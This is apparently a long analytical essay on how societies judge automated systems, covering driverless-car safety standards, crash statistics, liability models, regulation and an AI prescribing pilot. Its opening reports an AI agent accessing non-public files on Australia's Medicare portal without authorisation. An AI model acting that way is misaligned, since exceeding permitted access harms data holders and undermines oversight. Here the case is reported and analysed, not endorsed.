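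In June 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI got into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal, a government website with public health insurance data. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable." Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) reports that he ordered a forensic investigation and raised "extreme concern" with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

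A strong reaction to a small harm looks like what betrayal aversion would predict, but the news reports differ on what Albanese found unacceptable. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, applies the word to the hack, while Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Another 'Rogue' Agent Incident* (2026) applies it to the late notification. In Kobie (2026), *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, the main complaint is the delay of several months. People can resent learning in September about a break-in that happened in June without having any special attitude to machines.

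OpenAI may not have been to blame for all of the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra as well. Officials also had to worry about more than the small direct effects. Hollingworth reports that the breach may have affected three other government systems, and an investigator can't know at the start that the damage will be minor.

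A person who broke into the same portal could have faced criminal charges, but the agent can't, and a prime minister's anger at a company is a much milder sanction than prison. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed human hackers more than AI hackers for the same theft, and this case gives no reason to think governments would judge differently. If a contractor's employee had copied the files and the contractor had kept quiet for three months, the speeches might have been just as severe.

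### People who keep riding

Passengers have reacted far more mildly than officials. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, Waymo grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. Cruise's crash and suspension happened during that period. Sataua reports that Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week by November 2026, and that it kept operating on surface streets after the freeway ban.

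Waymo's ridership doubled between April 2025 and November 2026 despite the recalls, the injured child and the first freeway pause, which suggests that the public doesn't abandon driverless cars after every alarming story. Still, growth was slower than eWeek expected when it suggested that Waymo could reach a million weekly rides by early 2026. Ridership also depends on how many cars and cities a company has, and Waymo was opening in new places throughout, so these figures don't show whether trust rose or fell.

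The riders are also a small and willing group. If each took two rides a week, half a million weekly rides would need only 250,000 people. Most American adults have never ridden in a driverless car. The riders' choices show that a large market can exist while most people remain uneasy, but the riders would be too few to win a public vote on whether to allow the cars.

Riders also accept a risk in exchange for a trip, whereas the pedestrian in San Francisco, the child in Santa Monica and the workers on Route 101 were exposed to the risk without getting a trip. Older research found that people tolerate much more risk when they choose it, so we would expect passengers to be calm and neighbors to be angry even if both groups had the same opinion of the software.

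### News coverage and enforcement

A newspaper reader might get a worse impression of driverless cars than a passenger does. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) predicts that their crashes will receive "disproportionately outsized media coverage", as plane crashes do, and argues that vivid stories will make the risk seem larger. The argument is plausible but doesn't include a count of stories about similar crashes with human and automated drivers.

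Teoh and colleagues found no fatal driverless-car crashes in the federal reports for their study period. They assumed that none had gone unreported, because a death would have attracted a lot of media attention. That assumption would be unreasonable for human drivers, who kill about a hundred people a day in the United States. It is probably right for driverless cars, but the attention would reflect the rarity of such deaths as much as hostility to machines, since the first death on a new railway would also be national news.

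GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, believes the public standard for driverless cars is unfair. Its chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, said that people expect the cars to be "flawless" while accepting human deaths, and warned against overreacting to "a single viral video." His complaint is notable because GHSA doesn't represent carmakers. But Adkins is judging public attitudes, and he doesn't measure how people would have reacted to the same incident if a person had been driving.

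Crash data are also collected differently for automated vehicles. Until June 2025, companies had to report any physical contact involving an automated vehicle to NHTSA, even if the car only scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers seldom report such minor contact, and about half of all crashes of human-driven cars are never reported to the police. A journalist who compared the raw totals would therefore make automated vehicles look much worse than they are.

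Databases of AI incidents have a similar problem, because they include near misses and software faults that no human driver would report. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found 1.67 recorded incidents per million autonomous miles, compared with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. The machine figure is inflated, which makes the two rates look closer than they should. It counts some events that weren't crashes, and it divides incidents from several places by miles driven only in California.

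The crashes that become famous are also unlike the usual ones. Of the 159 crashes that Teoh and colleagues considered possibly reportable, the automated vehicle may have been the main contributor in only 23. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle. A crash in which someone rear-ends a Waymo at a red light makes a dull story, so readers mostly learn about the exceptions.

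*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that media reports reveal people's attitudes, though they are not always objective or complete. It cites a study by Stilgoe of the language people used after a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a truck and the car's owner died. Such work can show whether people described the crash as a betrayal, a mistake or a harm to be accepted for the sake of progress, but showing whether they would have used milder words about a human driver requires the same analysis of a similar crash in an ordinary car.

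### Finding a human case to compare

A company like Waymo is often better compared to a bus or trucking company than to a single motorist, because bus and trucking companies also have many vehicles on the road under one management. American regulators can order a trucking company to stop operating if they consider it an imminent hazard, so fleets with human drivers can be shut down too. A researcher could look for bus companies whose drivers had repeatedly entered construction closures and check how long regulators waited before acting. If they waited longer than California did with Waymo, after similar warnings and similar danger to workers, that would be reasonable evidence of a double standard.

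Researchers could also make a comparison within the federal crash reports. Teoh and colleagues excluded 107 incidents from their analysis because the automation wasn't engaged. In most of them, a person was driving. The cars carried the same sensors and belonged to the same kinds of companies as those that were driving themselves. Researchers could match these incidents by severity with crashes in which the software was driving, then count the news stories, police citations and official inquiries that followed each. The company's wealth and the car's strange look would be roughly the same in both groups. Many of the incidents were trivial, and reporters may not always have known who was driving, so the comparison might miss a modest difference. It would still be closer than any famous case to the judges' two taxis, where the company was the same and the driver was different.

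## Safety levels set by law and by regulators

California acted against Cruise and Waymo after particular incidents, but governments also set out in advance how safe an automated vehicle has to be. Survey respondents want machines several times as safe as human drivers, while governments set a much lower standard. The table shows the official standards as of early December 2026.

| Text | Status | Level of safety | Who must show it |
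|---|---|---|---|
| German ethics commission | Advice, published 2017 | Improvement on human driving | The state, through licensing |
| EU rule on fully automated vehicles | In force since 2022 | Parity with a comparable human-driven vehicle | The manufacturer |
| UN regulation on automated driving | Not yet in force | At least parity with a competent and careful driver | The manufacturer |
| British Automated Vehicles Act | Law since 2024, with safety principles in draft | At least parity with careful and competent drivers, and safer roads overall | The developer, to the transport secretary |
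| US federal vehicle safety law | In force | No unreasonable risk, with no human benchmark | The manufacturer certifies its own cars, and the regulator must show a defect |
| California's permit rules | In force | Safe to operate on public roads, with no human benchmark | The company, to the DMV |

### Improvement, parity and absolute levels

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the transport minister appointed and a former constitutional judge led, drew up twenty rules. Under the second, the state may license automated systems only if it expects them to produce "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving." Even a very small improvement would satisfy this rule. The commission also asked how much safer a system has to be for society to accept it, but left the question open.

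The commission compared automated driving to airbags. It considered a death from a faulty airbag a wrong, but did not think the manufacturer should be liable if it had done everything reasonable to prevent such deaths. Most of Koehler and Gershoff's participants turned down the safer car because its airbag might kill them. The commission, by contrast, did not think such a wrong outweighed the lives that airbags save.

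Its rules were only advice, although the minister promised to implement them, according to iMOVE. The binding EU rule, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), is slightly less strict. It covers driverless vehicles in set areas, on set routes and in car parks. It defines an unreasonable risk as one that is "increased compared to a manually driven vehicle" in similar services and situations, so a machine exactly as dangerous as human drivers would pass.

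A footnote to the same rule suggests an absolute level of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is one death per 250 million miles, compared with about one per 90 million for American drivers. But the manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the risk is no greater than in comparable transport, so the rule still requires only parity.

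The EU requires cars that park themselves to be safer than human drivers. Manufacturers may normally register no more than 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares the way for lifting that limit, starting with self-parking cars. These must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in their path at speeds of up to 30 kilometers per hour, whereas human drivers scrape cars and occasionally hit people in car parks. The standard is easier to meet in a car park than it would be on a road, because a slow car can stop almost at once.

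The UN has drafted two sets of rules, one for countries that accept each other's vehicle approvals, including Britain and the EU members, and one for countries with other systems, such as the United States. UN News (2026) reports that automated vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The first set is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on July 30, 2026, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. The second set takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026), so it doesn't bind American companies yet.

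The US National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act aims to protect the public from "unreasonable risk" of accidents but doesn't define that risk by comparison with a human driver. Federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, not how well a car drives itself. Self-driving cars need a permit in California, and state law requires the DMV to be satisfied that they are safe to operate on public roads. State law doesn't set a human benchmark either, so officials have wide discretion over what "safe" means.

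### Careful, competent and average drivers

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act sets a higher standard than the average human driver. It requires safety principles that aim for automated cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for roads in Great Britain to become safer overall. The government published draft principles in June 2026. The consultation closed on September 9, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

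The draft in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets the minimum safety level for automated vehicles at that of careful and competent human drivers. The department reasons that matching these drivers would make the roads safer, because they drive better than average. If they crash a third less often than the average driver, a vehicle that matched them would be 1.5 times as safe as the average driver, far below the four to five times demanded in the Chinese and Korean surveys.

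The draft also affects which data a company can use, because comparisons with humans should be with British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is relative to all drivers in its American cities. Compared with drivers who crash a third less often, the same record would be a reduction of about 73%. The department cites earlier Waymo results as evidence that machines can beat the average driver, but warns that they come from one operator and may not apply in Britain.

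The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes "careful and competent" as the British legal benchmark for human driving. In that sense, the standard for machines is the one that already applies to people. But most people who drive carelessly never face a court, whereas a company must meet the standard before its cars can carry anyone.

Officials can use the phrase "careful and competent driver" to mean different levels of skill. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a test that defines such a driver as someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. A company that met this standard would be matching a small and highly skilled group, although this would still legally count as parity with a careful and competent driver.

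Under the British draft, the total number of crashes matters, but cars should also avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. A car that greatly reduced deaths among drivers but killed more cyclists could therefore fail, even if it saved lives overall. The multiples people name in surveys do not capture this, because respondents name one level of safety for everybody.

### How many miles a proof takes

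A standard of parity with human drivers is useful only if someone can tell whether a car has met it. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organization, calculated how much driving that test would require. They used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers.

Suppose a machine is exactly as deadly as human drivers, who cause h deaths per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without killing anyone is about e^(−hn). To be 95% confident that a machine with no deaths is at least as safe as humans, a tester needs that chance to be no more than 5%:

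e^(−hn) = 0.05, so n = ln 20 / h ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death along the way would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo's total at the end of June 2026 was just under 275 million miles.

Detecting a small advantage is much harder. Over a billion miles, human drivers would cause about 11 deaths and a machine with 20% fewer would cause about 9. Either number could easily be three higher or lower by chance, so a gap of two is weak evidence that the machine is safer. Over 11 billion miles, the expected deaths are about 120 and 96, and a gap of 24 is large compared with chance variation of about 10. Kalra and Paddock estimate that a good chance of detecting a 20% improvement requires 11 billion miles, which their hundred cars would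 take about 500 years to drive.

Requiring proof that a machine is as safe as a human driver can mean, in practice, that it has to be much safer. Suppose a regulator required 275 million miles without a death. A machine four times as safe as humans would be expected to cause 0.75 deaths over that distance, so it would fail the test about 53% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would have to be about 28 times as safe as humans. A longer test that allowed a few deaths would also improve the company's chances, but the company would need permission to put enough cars on the road to cover the distance before it had proved they were safe.

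The EU's footnote creates a similar problem, because showing that a type of vehicle causes no more than one death per 10 million hours would take about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 cars, the most a manufacturer can normally register of one type in a year, would need five and a half years to reach that total if each car drove ten hours a day. The registration limit protects the public from an unproven system, but it also slows the collection of evidence needed to show that the system is safe.

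Injuries are more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. By Kalra and Paddock's method, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show parity with the human rate of reported injuries. In practice, any large fleet injures someone, so the test becomes a comparison of injury rates, like Waymo's. However, a machine can be better at avoiding nonfatal injuries than at avoiding deaths. Major software updates also make earlier miles weaker evidence, because the updated car may drive differently.

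### What regulators accept instead

None of the British, EU or UN texts requires a company to prove its vehicles' death rate before launch. British respondents had suggested targets such as a set percentage fewer collisions, or matching the safest part of the driving population. These resemble the two scales that Shariff and colleagues used in their surveys. The Department for Transport rejected numerical targets because trials in Britain would be too small to produce statistically significant results. Crash figures also arrive too late to help decide whether to authorize a vehicle, and police records are unreliable in some areas.

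The department would instead look for careful behavior, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to bad weather. It assumes that cars that behave like careful drivers will be just as safe. This assumption is reasonable for situations the tests cover, but machines can fail in ways that humans don't. Cruise's taxi could have passed every ordinary test of braking and steering and still have dragged a pedestrian it hadn't detected underneath it. The annual review the Act requires could reveal such failures, but only after the cars are in use.

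The UN rules use a safety case, in which the company sets out its claims about the car's safety and the arguments and evidence for them. Sidley contrasts this with a single required performance figure. A safety case can combine simulations, track tests and road miles, so it is practical long before anyone has driven 275 million miles. However, the result depends on the judgment of the officials who read it, and two of them could disagree about the same car.

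Under the EU rule, the manufacturer chooses the criteria for an acceptable risk, taking account of accident data and the performance of careful human drivers. The approval authority then checks the manufacturer's safety argument through documents, spot checks and tests. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, objected to this in its comments on the draft. It wanted authorities to set the acceptable level of risk, count serious injuries as well as deaths, and tighten the standard over time. A company that chooses its own criteria has a reason to choose ones it can meet, and the authority may know less about the system than the company does.

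The American federal system puts more of the burden of proof on the government. A manufacturer certifies that its cars meet the equipment standards and can sell them without prior approval. To force a recall, NHTSA must show that the car violates a standard or has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. An unproven car can therefore reach the road sooner than in Europe, but the company can still face recalls, lawsuits and state permit decisions afterward.

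### Losing a permit after one incident

California can suspend a permit without evidence about a fleet's average safety. The DMV's grounds for suspending Cruise included an unreasonable risk to the public, and its rules call for immediate suspension when the safety of people on the road requires it. A company can therefore lose its permit even if its cars have a better crash record than human drivers, as the freeway ban on Waymo also suggests.

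Regulators have good reason to act on a single crash that reveals a fault across the fleet, but their power to suspend permits makes the safety target stricter in practice than the written standard. Suppose, for illustration, that one fatal crash in ten leads to a suspension. Over a billion miles, cars as safe as human drivers would cause about 11 deaths, and the company would have only a one in three chance of avoiding a suspension. To have a 90% chance, its cars would have to be about ten times as safe as human drivers.

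This target depends on both how often deaths occur and how often a death leads to a suspension. If only one fatal crash in fifty led to a suspension, cars about twice as safe as humans would have the same 90% chance. Anything that makes a suspension less likely after a crash, such as prompt and honest reporting, could therefore be worth a great deal to a company.

Britain may end up with a similar gap. The Department for Transport suggests that its behavioral principles could also help officials judge a single collision after deployment and decide on sanctions. Even careful human drivers sometimes make mistakes, so if officials treated every serious mistake as proof that a car was not careful and competent, they would in effect be requiring perfection under a standard of parity.

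### An AI that prescribes acne treatment

In medicine, a safety standard can rely on restricted treatments and physician review rather than a crash rate. On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a visit to a doctor. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the terms. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

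Nobody has to approve a newly licensed dermatologist's first 100 acne prescriptions, and routine weekly sampling would be unusual. But American doctors first spend years treating patients under supervision, so 100 patients is a very short apprenticeship by comparison, though for a much narrower job. Physician assistants may be a closer comparison, because some states require a doctor to review part of their work even after they qualify. The pilot therefore involves stricter checks than a new specialist faces, but in some respects more lenient ones than a trainee faces.

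The review stages can detect common mistakes but not rare ones. By the same reasoning as for road deaths, if reviewers found no serious errors in 100 patients, the error rate could still be as high as about 3%, or about 0.6% after 500 patients. Those rates would be alarming for a powerful drug, but the restriction to skin treatments keeps the likely harm small. As Becker's describes them, the stages count patients and do not compare the AI's errors with those of doctors. A fair test of parity would have physicians review the AI's prescriptions together with a similar set written by other physicians, without knowing which were which.

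The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, also lacks a human benchmark for the systems it classes as high-risk. It requires human oversight, "acceptable" remaining risks and "appropriate" accuracy. A hiring system could therefore comply while making more mistakes than a good recruiter, or fail to comply while making fewer, depending on how its provider and the authorities interpret those words. Cars fall mostly under separate vehicle rules. The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) gives their new start dates as December 2027 and August 2028.

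The experiments on handovers suggest that human oversight could also affect who is blamed. A law that makes a person responsible for checking an AI may protect patients or job applicants, but that person can then be blamed when the check fails.

### Public reaction as a reason for a standard

Officials know that people may want more than parity. When an earlier British government proposed the "competent and careful" standard, 56% of respondents to its consultation supported it and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, but others doubted that machines could meet this one or that it would reduce collisions, so the 39% does not show how many people wanted extra safety.

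The Department for Transport later commissioned six public workshops. Participants moderately supported the standard, and liked it more once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's level. They usually described careful driving as a set of behaviors, and some suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark. They demanded less than survey respondents had. Unlike the survey respondents, who were moving a slider, workshop participants had time to ask what the standard meant. But six workshops are too few to show what the whole country would accept.

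Some official reasoning does consider public confidence. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving considered automated driving justifiable only if attacks on the computer systems would not "lastingly shatter people's confidence in road transport." This condition concerns hacking and does not set a required crash rate. Dutch respondents also weighed hacking more heavily than technical failure. In Britain, the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, recommended publishing a safety standard partly to reassure the public. The EU rule's stated reasons do not include public reaction.

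The British consultation came closest to using public reaction to set the safety level itself. Some respondents warned that parity might reduce acceptance, and the research group DG Cities found that a higher standard could significantly increase support. The department still chose parity, arguing that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard and that going beyond the UN rules would burden developers and delay the safety benefits.

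## Models of developer incentives and of the cost of delay

Regulators and courts influence developers partly through money. A developer that expects a crash to be expensive can make its cars safer, charge more for them, launch them later or keep them off some roads. These choices affect how many people get hurt.

### Liability and care

Economists who study accident law start with a simple case. Suppose an average crash does $100,000 of harm and the developer has to pay all of it. The developer will then buy any safety improvement that costs less than $100,000 per crash prevented and skip those that cost more. Let x be its safety spending per mile, p(x) the number of crashes per mile at that level of spending, and L what it pays per crash. It keeps spending until one more dollar saves exactly one dollar in payments:

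−p′(x) × L = 1.

If L equals the harm, the last dollar spent on safety also prevents exactly one dollar of harm. Economists call this efficient care.

Suppose courts charge $156,000 for the same crash because a machine caused it. The developer will pay for a fix that costs $130,000 per crash prevented, so its cars become safer. But fares go up, and some people who would have taken a driverless taxi will drive themselves instead. If human drivers crash much more often, the higher fares could cause more crashes than the fix prevents. The developer might also give up on the product. *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (Marchant and Bazzi, 2020) gives the example of vaccines, which lawsuits were driving off the American market before Congress intervened in 1986.

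To make a manufacturer pay for a crash, the injured person in most American states has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. Marchant and Bazzi expect this requirement to protect developers very little, because an expert who already knows how the crash happened can nearly always point to a few lines of code that would have prevented it. A good overall safety record may not help much either. General Motors once argued that its pickup trucks with fuel tanks on their sides were safer overall than trucks with tanks at the rear, but judges and juries considered only the kind of crash in front of them. The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld is more optimistic and thinks courts will accept automated vehicles that testing shows to be at least twice as safe as human-driven ones.

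### When a company decides to launch

*Smart Products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2020) models a company that chooses how much to invest in safety, when to start selling automated cars and what to charge for them. Buyers can choose an ordinary car instead. The model uses American figures where they exist, such as 7.4 insurance claims a year per 100 cars and average damage of about $39,000 per accident. The paper then varies the share of the damage that the company must pay.

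Giving the company a larger share of liability delays the launch, raises the price and slows sales. In the long run it also makes the cars safer, because a company with many cars on the road saves more from each improvement. In the early years it makes them less safe, because the company expects low sales for a long time and invests less. For the first eight years, the technology is safest if the company pays nothing. The heaviest liability produces the safest cars only after 20 years.

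In Dawid and Muehlheusser's model, the company never develops the car if it has to pay more than 29% of the damage. They had no data on what it costs to make the cars safer, so they picked a value that guarantees a cutoff somewhere below 100%. The 29% figure is not an estimate of what real companies could bear. The company in the model also has no competitors and never pays more than the harm it causes. The model therefore shows what happens when costs move from users to a manufacturer, but offers little evidence about courts that overcharge.

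The company in the model invests in safety even when it isn't liable for crashes, because buyers who bear the cost of crashes will pay less for a dangerous car. Dawid and Muehlheusser also tried a rule that makes the company fully liable for crashes until its cars reach a set level of safety, and not liable after that. Under this rule, the company hurries to reach that level.

Other models have different results. De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues (2021), in *Car accidents in the age of robots*, found that strict liability, which applies even without carelessness, improves research spending and speeds up adoption if it covers human drivers as well as manufacturers. Drivers in their model can escape liability by buying an automated car, which makes these cars more attractive. Shavell, in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, considers a future in which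 all cars drive themselves. In that model, strict manufacturer liability leaves accident risks about the same as no liability would, and a rule that sends damages to the state works better.

Evidence from real companies is mixed as well. Dawid and Muehlheusser cite a 1988 survey in which about a third of firms said the threat of liability had led them to make products safer, and as many said it had led them not to introduce a product. Galasso and Luo later found in one study that weaker liability reduced innovation in the health sector, but in another that greater liability for suppliers of medical implants also reduced it.

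### A break-even rule

The cost of harsher treatment can be turned into a safety margin. Let human drivers have h crashes per million miles and pay L per crash on average. Let a machine have r crashes per million miles and pay m times as much for each. The two bills are equal when

r × mL = h × L, so r = h/m.

The machine therefore needs a share 1 − 1/m fewer crashes to cost its owner no more than human drivers would.

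The two experiments by Rachlinski and Wistrich give a rough value for m. Judges put 52% of the fault on the company when its taxi drove itself and 43% when a person drove, and their average awards for pain and suffering were $330,000 and $256,000. Multiplying the two ratios gives

m = (52/43) × (330/256) ≈ 1.56,

which calls for about 36% fewer crashes.

This calculation combines two studies. In one, judges divided the fault for a minor injury; in the other, different judges set an award for a more serious injury. If some judges raised the award because they blamed the machine more, multiplying the ratios may count the same disapproval twice. The median awards were equal, so the second ratio depends on the highest and lowest awards. The table shows how much the result changes when the same data are used in other ways.

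| What is compared | m | Fewer crashes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fault only, since median awards were equal | 1.21 | 17% |
| Average award only, for a victim who did nothing wrong | 1.29 | 22% |
| Share of fault and average award | 1.56 | 36% |
| Chance that the company pays anything, and average award | 1.69 | 41% |
| Share of fault, and average award with very large sums scaled down | 1.73 | 42% |

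The fourth row uses the shares of judges who would have made the company pay something (67% for the self-driving taxi and 51% for the human driver) and assumes the average payment is otherwise the same.

These figures are all far below the 75 to 80% reduction in crashes implied by the surveys in China and South Korea, which would require m to be four or five. Passengers seem to want much more safety than judges' harsher treatment would force a company to provide. With Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injury crashes, each crash could cost the company more than five times as much as a human driver's crash before its total crash costs exceeded those of human drivers.

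### Insurance limits and the size of a fleet

A larger difference in cost comes from the ability to pay, not from attitudes to machines. A private driver seldom pays more than their insurance covers, while a large company can pay for all the harm. Suppose nine out of ten crashes do $20,000 of harm each and the tenth does $1 million. Drivers with $50,000 of coverage would pay $230,000 for the ten crashes, and a company would pay $1.18 million. That makes m about 5.1, so the company would need about 80% fewer crashes to pay the same total as the drivers, even if courts treated both alike.

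Although the numbers are invented, the example suggests that full payment alone could produce a margin as large as the one in the surveys. It is also harder to call the company's burden unfair when the company pays exactly what its crashes cost and drivers pay too little to have a reason to take efficient care. The gap would be smaller if the company replaced taxis whose owners already carry more insurance.

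Governments can widen or narrow the gap. Rachlinski and Wistrich note that Germany doubled the maximum liability for a death or injury when it legalized automated vehicles. For claims large enough to reach the new limit, m is two, so a company would have to halve the number of those claims to pay the same total.

The manufacturer also answers for its whole fleet. If one company's cars did a tenth of all American driving and killed 80% fewer people per mile than human drivers do, the cars would still kill about 720 people a year. Marchant and Bazzi describe an experiment in which adults eligible for jury service judged two chemical companies, one with two accidents in 10,000 trips and the other with two in 50,000. Participants thought the companies equally reckless, although the first had five times the accident rate. Marchant and Bazzi suggest that this habit of ignoring the number of trips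 could help developers of automated vehicles, since safer cars have fewer accidents. That is true while fleets are small, but a company with millions of cars would have many accidents however safe each car was.

Punitive damages can raise m further, and they are hard to predict. If one crash in a thousand led to a punitive award a thousand times the ordinary payment, the average cost of a crash would double. In 1999 a jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.9 billion, nearly all of it punitive, after a rear-end collision badly burned the people in one of its cars. The company had rejected a safer fuel tank that would have cost $8.59 more per vehicle. A developer that fears such a verdict may respond to the worst case rather than the average.

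### Waiting, and choosing the roads

If crashes are expensive for a developer, it can delay its launch until its cars crash less often. Dieter Zetsche, then chief executive of the carmaker Daimler, said that the public would not tolerate automated cars that caused even a tenth as many deaths as ordinary ones. "They will have to be a hundred times better," he said, and added that this would be technically very difficult. His statement shows that he expected automated cars to need to be much safer than ordinary ones, but not that Daimler postponed a car that was otherwise ready. Developers have also missed many launch dates because driving was harder to automate than they expected, and an outsider can't easily tell those delays from ones caused by a higher safety target.

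Developers can also start where crashes are least likely. Figures that IIHS took from Waymo's reports show that the company's driverless miles in Phoenix grew from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. San Francisco followed in 2022 and reached 13.5 million miles in 2024, and Los Angeles followed in 2023 and reached 5 million. Starting in Phoenix fits this strategy, because the city has wide streets and little rain. Expanding to San Francisco before Los Angeles doesn't fit as well, because human drivers in San Francisco have more than twice as many injury crashes per mile as those in Los Angeles.

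Starting on easy roads is sensible whether or not people judge machines harshly, and no data show that fear of blame determined the order in which Waymo entered cities. If fear of blame did keep companies off difficult roads, many preventable injuries could result. Waymo's reported reduction in injury crashes is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, so the cars may prevent the most injuries on the streets where people crash most.

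### Keeping a driver to share the blame

Experiments on shared control suggest that a company could also pay less compensation by requiring a person to supervise the car, because that person will probably take much of the blame when it crashes. The Miami jury gave Tesla a third of the liability and the driver two-thirds. Leaving punitive damages aside, a company that paid a third of the compensation for each crash could have three times as many crashes for the same total cost. Marchant and Bazzi think it would be hard to argue that a car gave too little warning if it alerts its driver, monitors the response and pulls over if there is none.

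Volvo, by contrast, promised to "accept full liability whenever one of its cars is in autonomous mode," and Waymo also accepts responsibility for how its cars drive. A car that drives itself but may need the driver to take over at any moment would be ideal for a company that mainly wanted someone else to blame. Rachlinski and Wistrich reported in 2022 that manufacturers were not selling such cars, because developers had found that a driver can need as long as 40 seconds to take over.

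A supervising driver catches some of the software's mistakes, and a car that needs one is easier to build, so it is conjecture that any company keeps a driver to shift blame. But whatever companies intend, they have an incentive to keep the driver, because a developer that removes the driver takes on nearly all the liability, even if the car has become safer.

### Secrecy before and after a crash

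After a bad crash, a company may be tempted to leave out the worst details. The company profits from concealment if honesty would cost it more than the penalty for hiding the facts multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Harsher reactions to machines raise the cost of honesty, but they probably raise the penalty as well. Marchant and Bazzi call concealment perhaps the greatest risk factor for punitive damages. They attribute a $289 million verdict against Monsanto, the maker of the weedkiller Roundup, to jurors' belief that the company had hidden evidence of danger. The number of similar lawsuits rose from 5,000 to more than 13,000 within months of the first verdicts.

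In one documented case, Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports. Cruise may have feared a harsher reaction because a machine was driving, but that is conjecture, since people and companies hide ordinary accidents too.

Developers can also be secretive long before a crash, by not writing down their safety analysis. The jury in the fuel tank case saw a 1973 memo in which a young engineer weighed the cost of safer tanks against the lives they would save. There is no evidence that General Motors ever used the memo in a decision. In experiments by Kip Viscusi, mock jurors were more likely to award punitive damages, and awarded more, when a company had done this kind of analysis. Their awards were higher still when the company had placed a higher value on human life. A developer that studies which dangers to fix first therefore creates evidence against itself, even though the study may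 save lives.

Outsiders often lack data on automated vehicles. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* counts 681 reported collisions involving automated vehicles in the city between July 2021 and May 2025. It argues that officials still can't assess the vehicles objectively because too little of the data is public. Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) links limited safety data to public distrust, and that distrust to strict bills in Congress. If so, companies that keep data private to avoid criticism may face stricter rules as a result. Waymo, which has the strongest record, publishes detailed comparisons with human drivers, but a company with a weaker record has less reason to do so.

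### The price of a safety promise

Safety is the main public argument for automated vehicles, but advertising it may make a later crash more expensive for the developer. Marchant and Bazzi call this a "catch-22." Developers need the public to believe that the cars are safer, but jurors who believe it may feel betrayed when one hurts somebody. Marchant and Bazzi cite an industry paper that found companies stating or implying that automated vehicles could eliminate or nearly eliminate deaths and injuries. In lawsuits over Toyotas that accelerated unexpectedly, plaintiffs' lawyers repeatedly and successfully used the company's safety advertising against it.

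Shariff and colleagues end their paper by suggesting that, psychologically, advocates' emphasis on safety may be misplaced. They list other benefits a company could advertise. Passengers could use their commute, which averages 52 minutes a day for Americans, for something else, and people who can't drive because of age or disability could travel alone. If people think of driverless taxis as conveniences, like refrigerators, more than as safety devices, like fire alarms, a crash should make them less angry.

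This is a reasonable guess based on the experiments with safety products, but those experiments didn't vary how a carmaker advertised. The Miami verdict against Tesla supports the guess only weakly, because it concerned misleading marketing. A true claim of 82% fewer injury crashes, unlike a promise that nobody will get hurt, allows for the remaining crashes and could even persuade a juror to be lenient. An experiment would need to compare an accurate claim, an exaggerated claim and no claim before the same crash.

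A strong warning reaches the person who buys or rides in the car but not the pedestrian the car hits, and it doesn't excuse a manufacturer that could have removed the danger by changing the design. Labels stating that smoking causes cancer gave cigarette companies some legal protection, but Marchant and Bazzi think that a similar label on a car that is safer than a human driver would mislead the public and frighten customers away.

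### When one company's failure hurts the others

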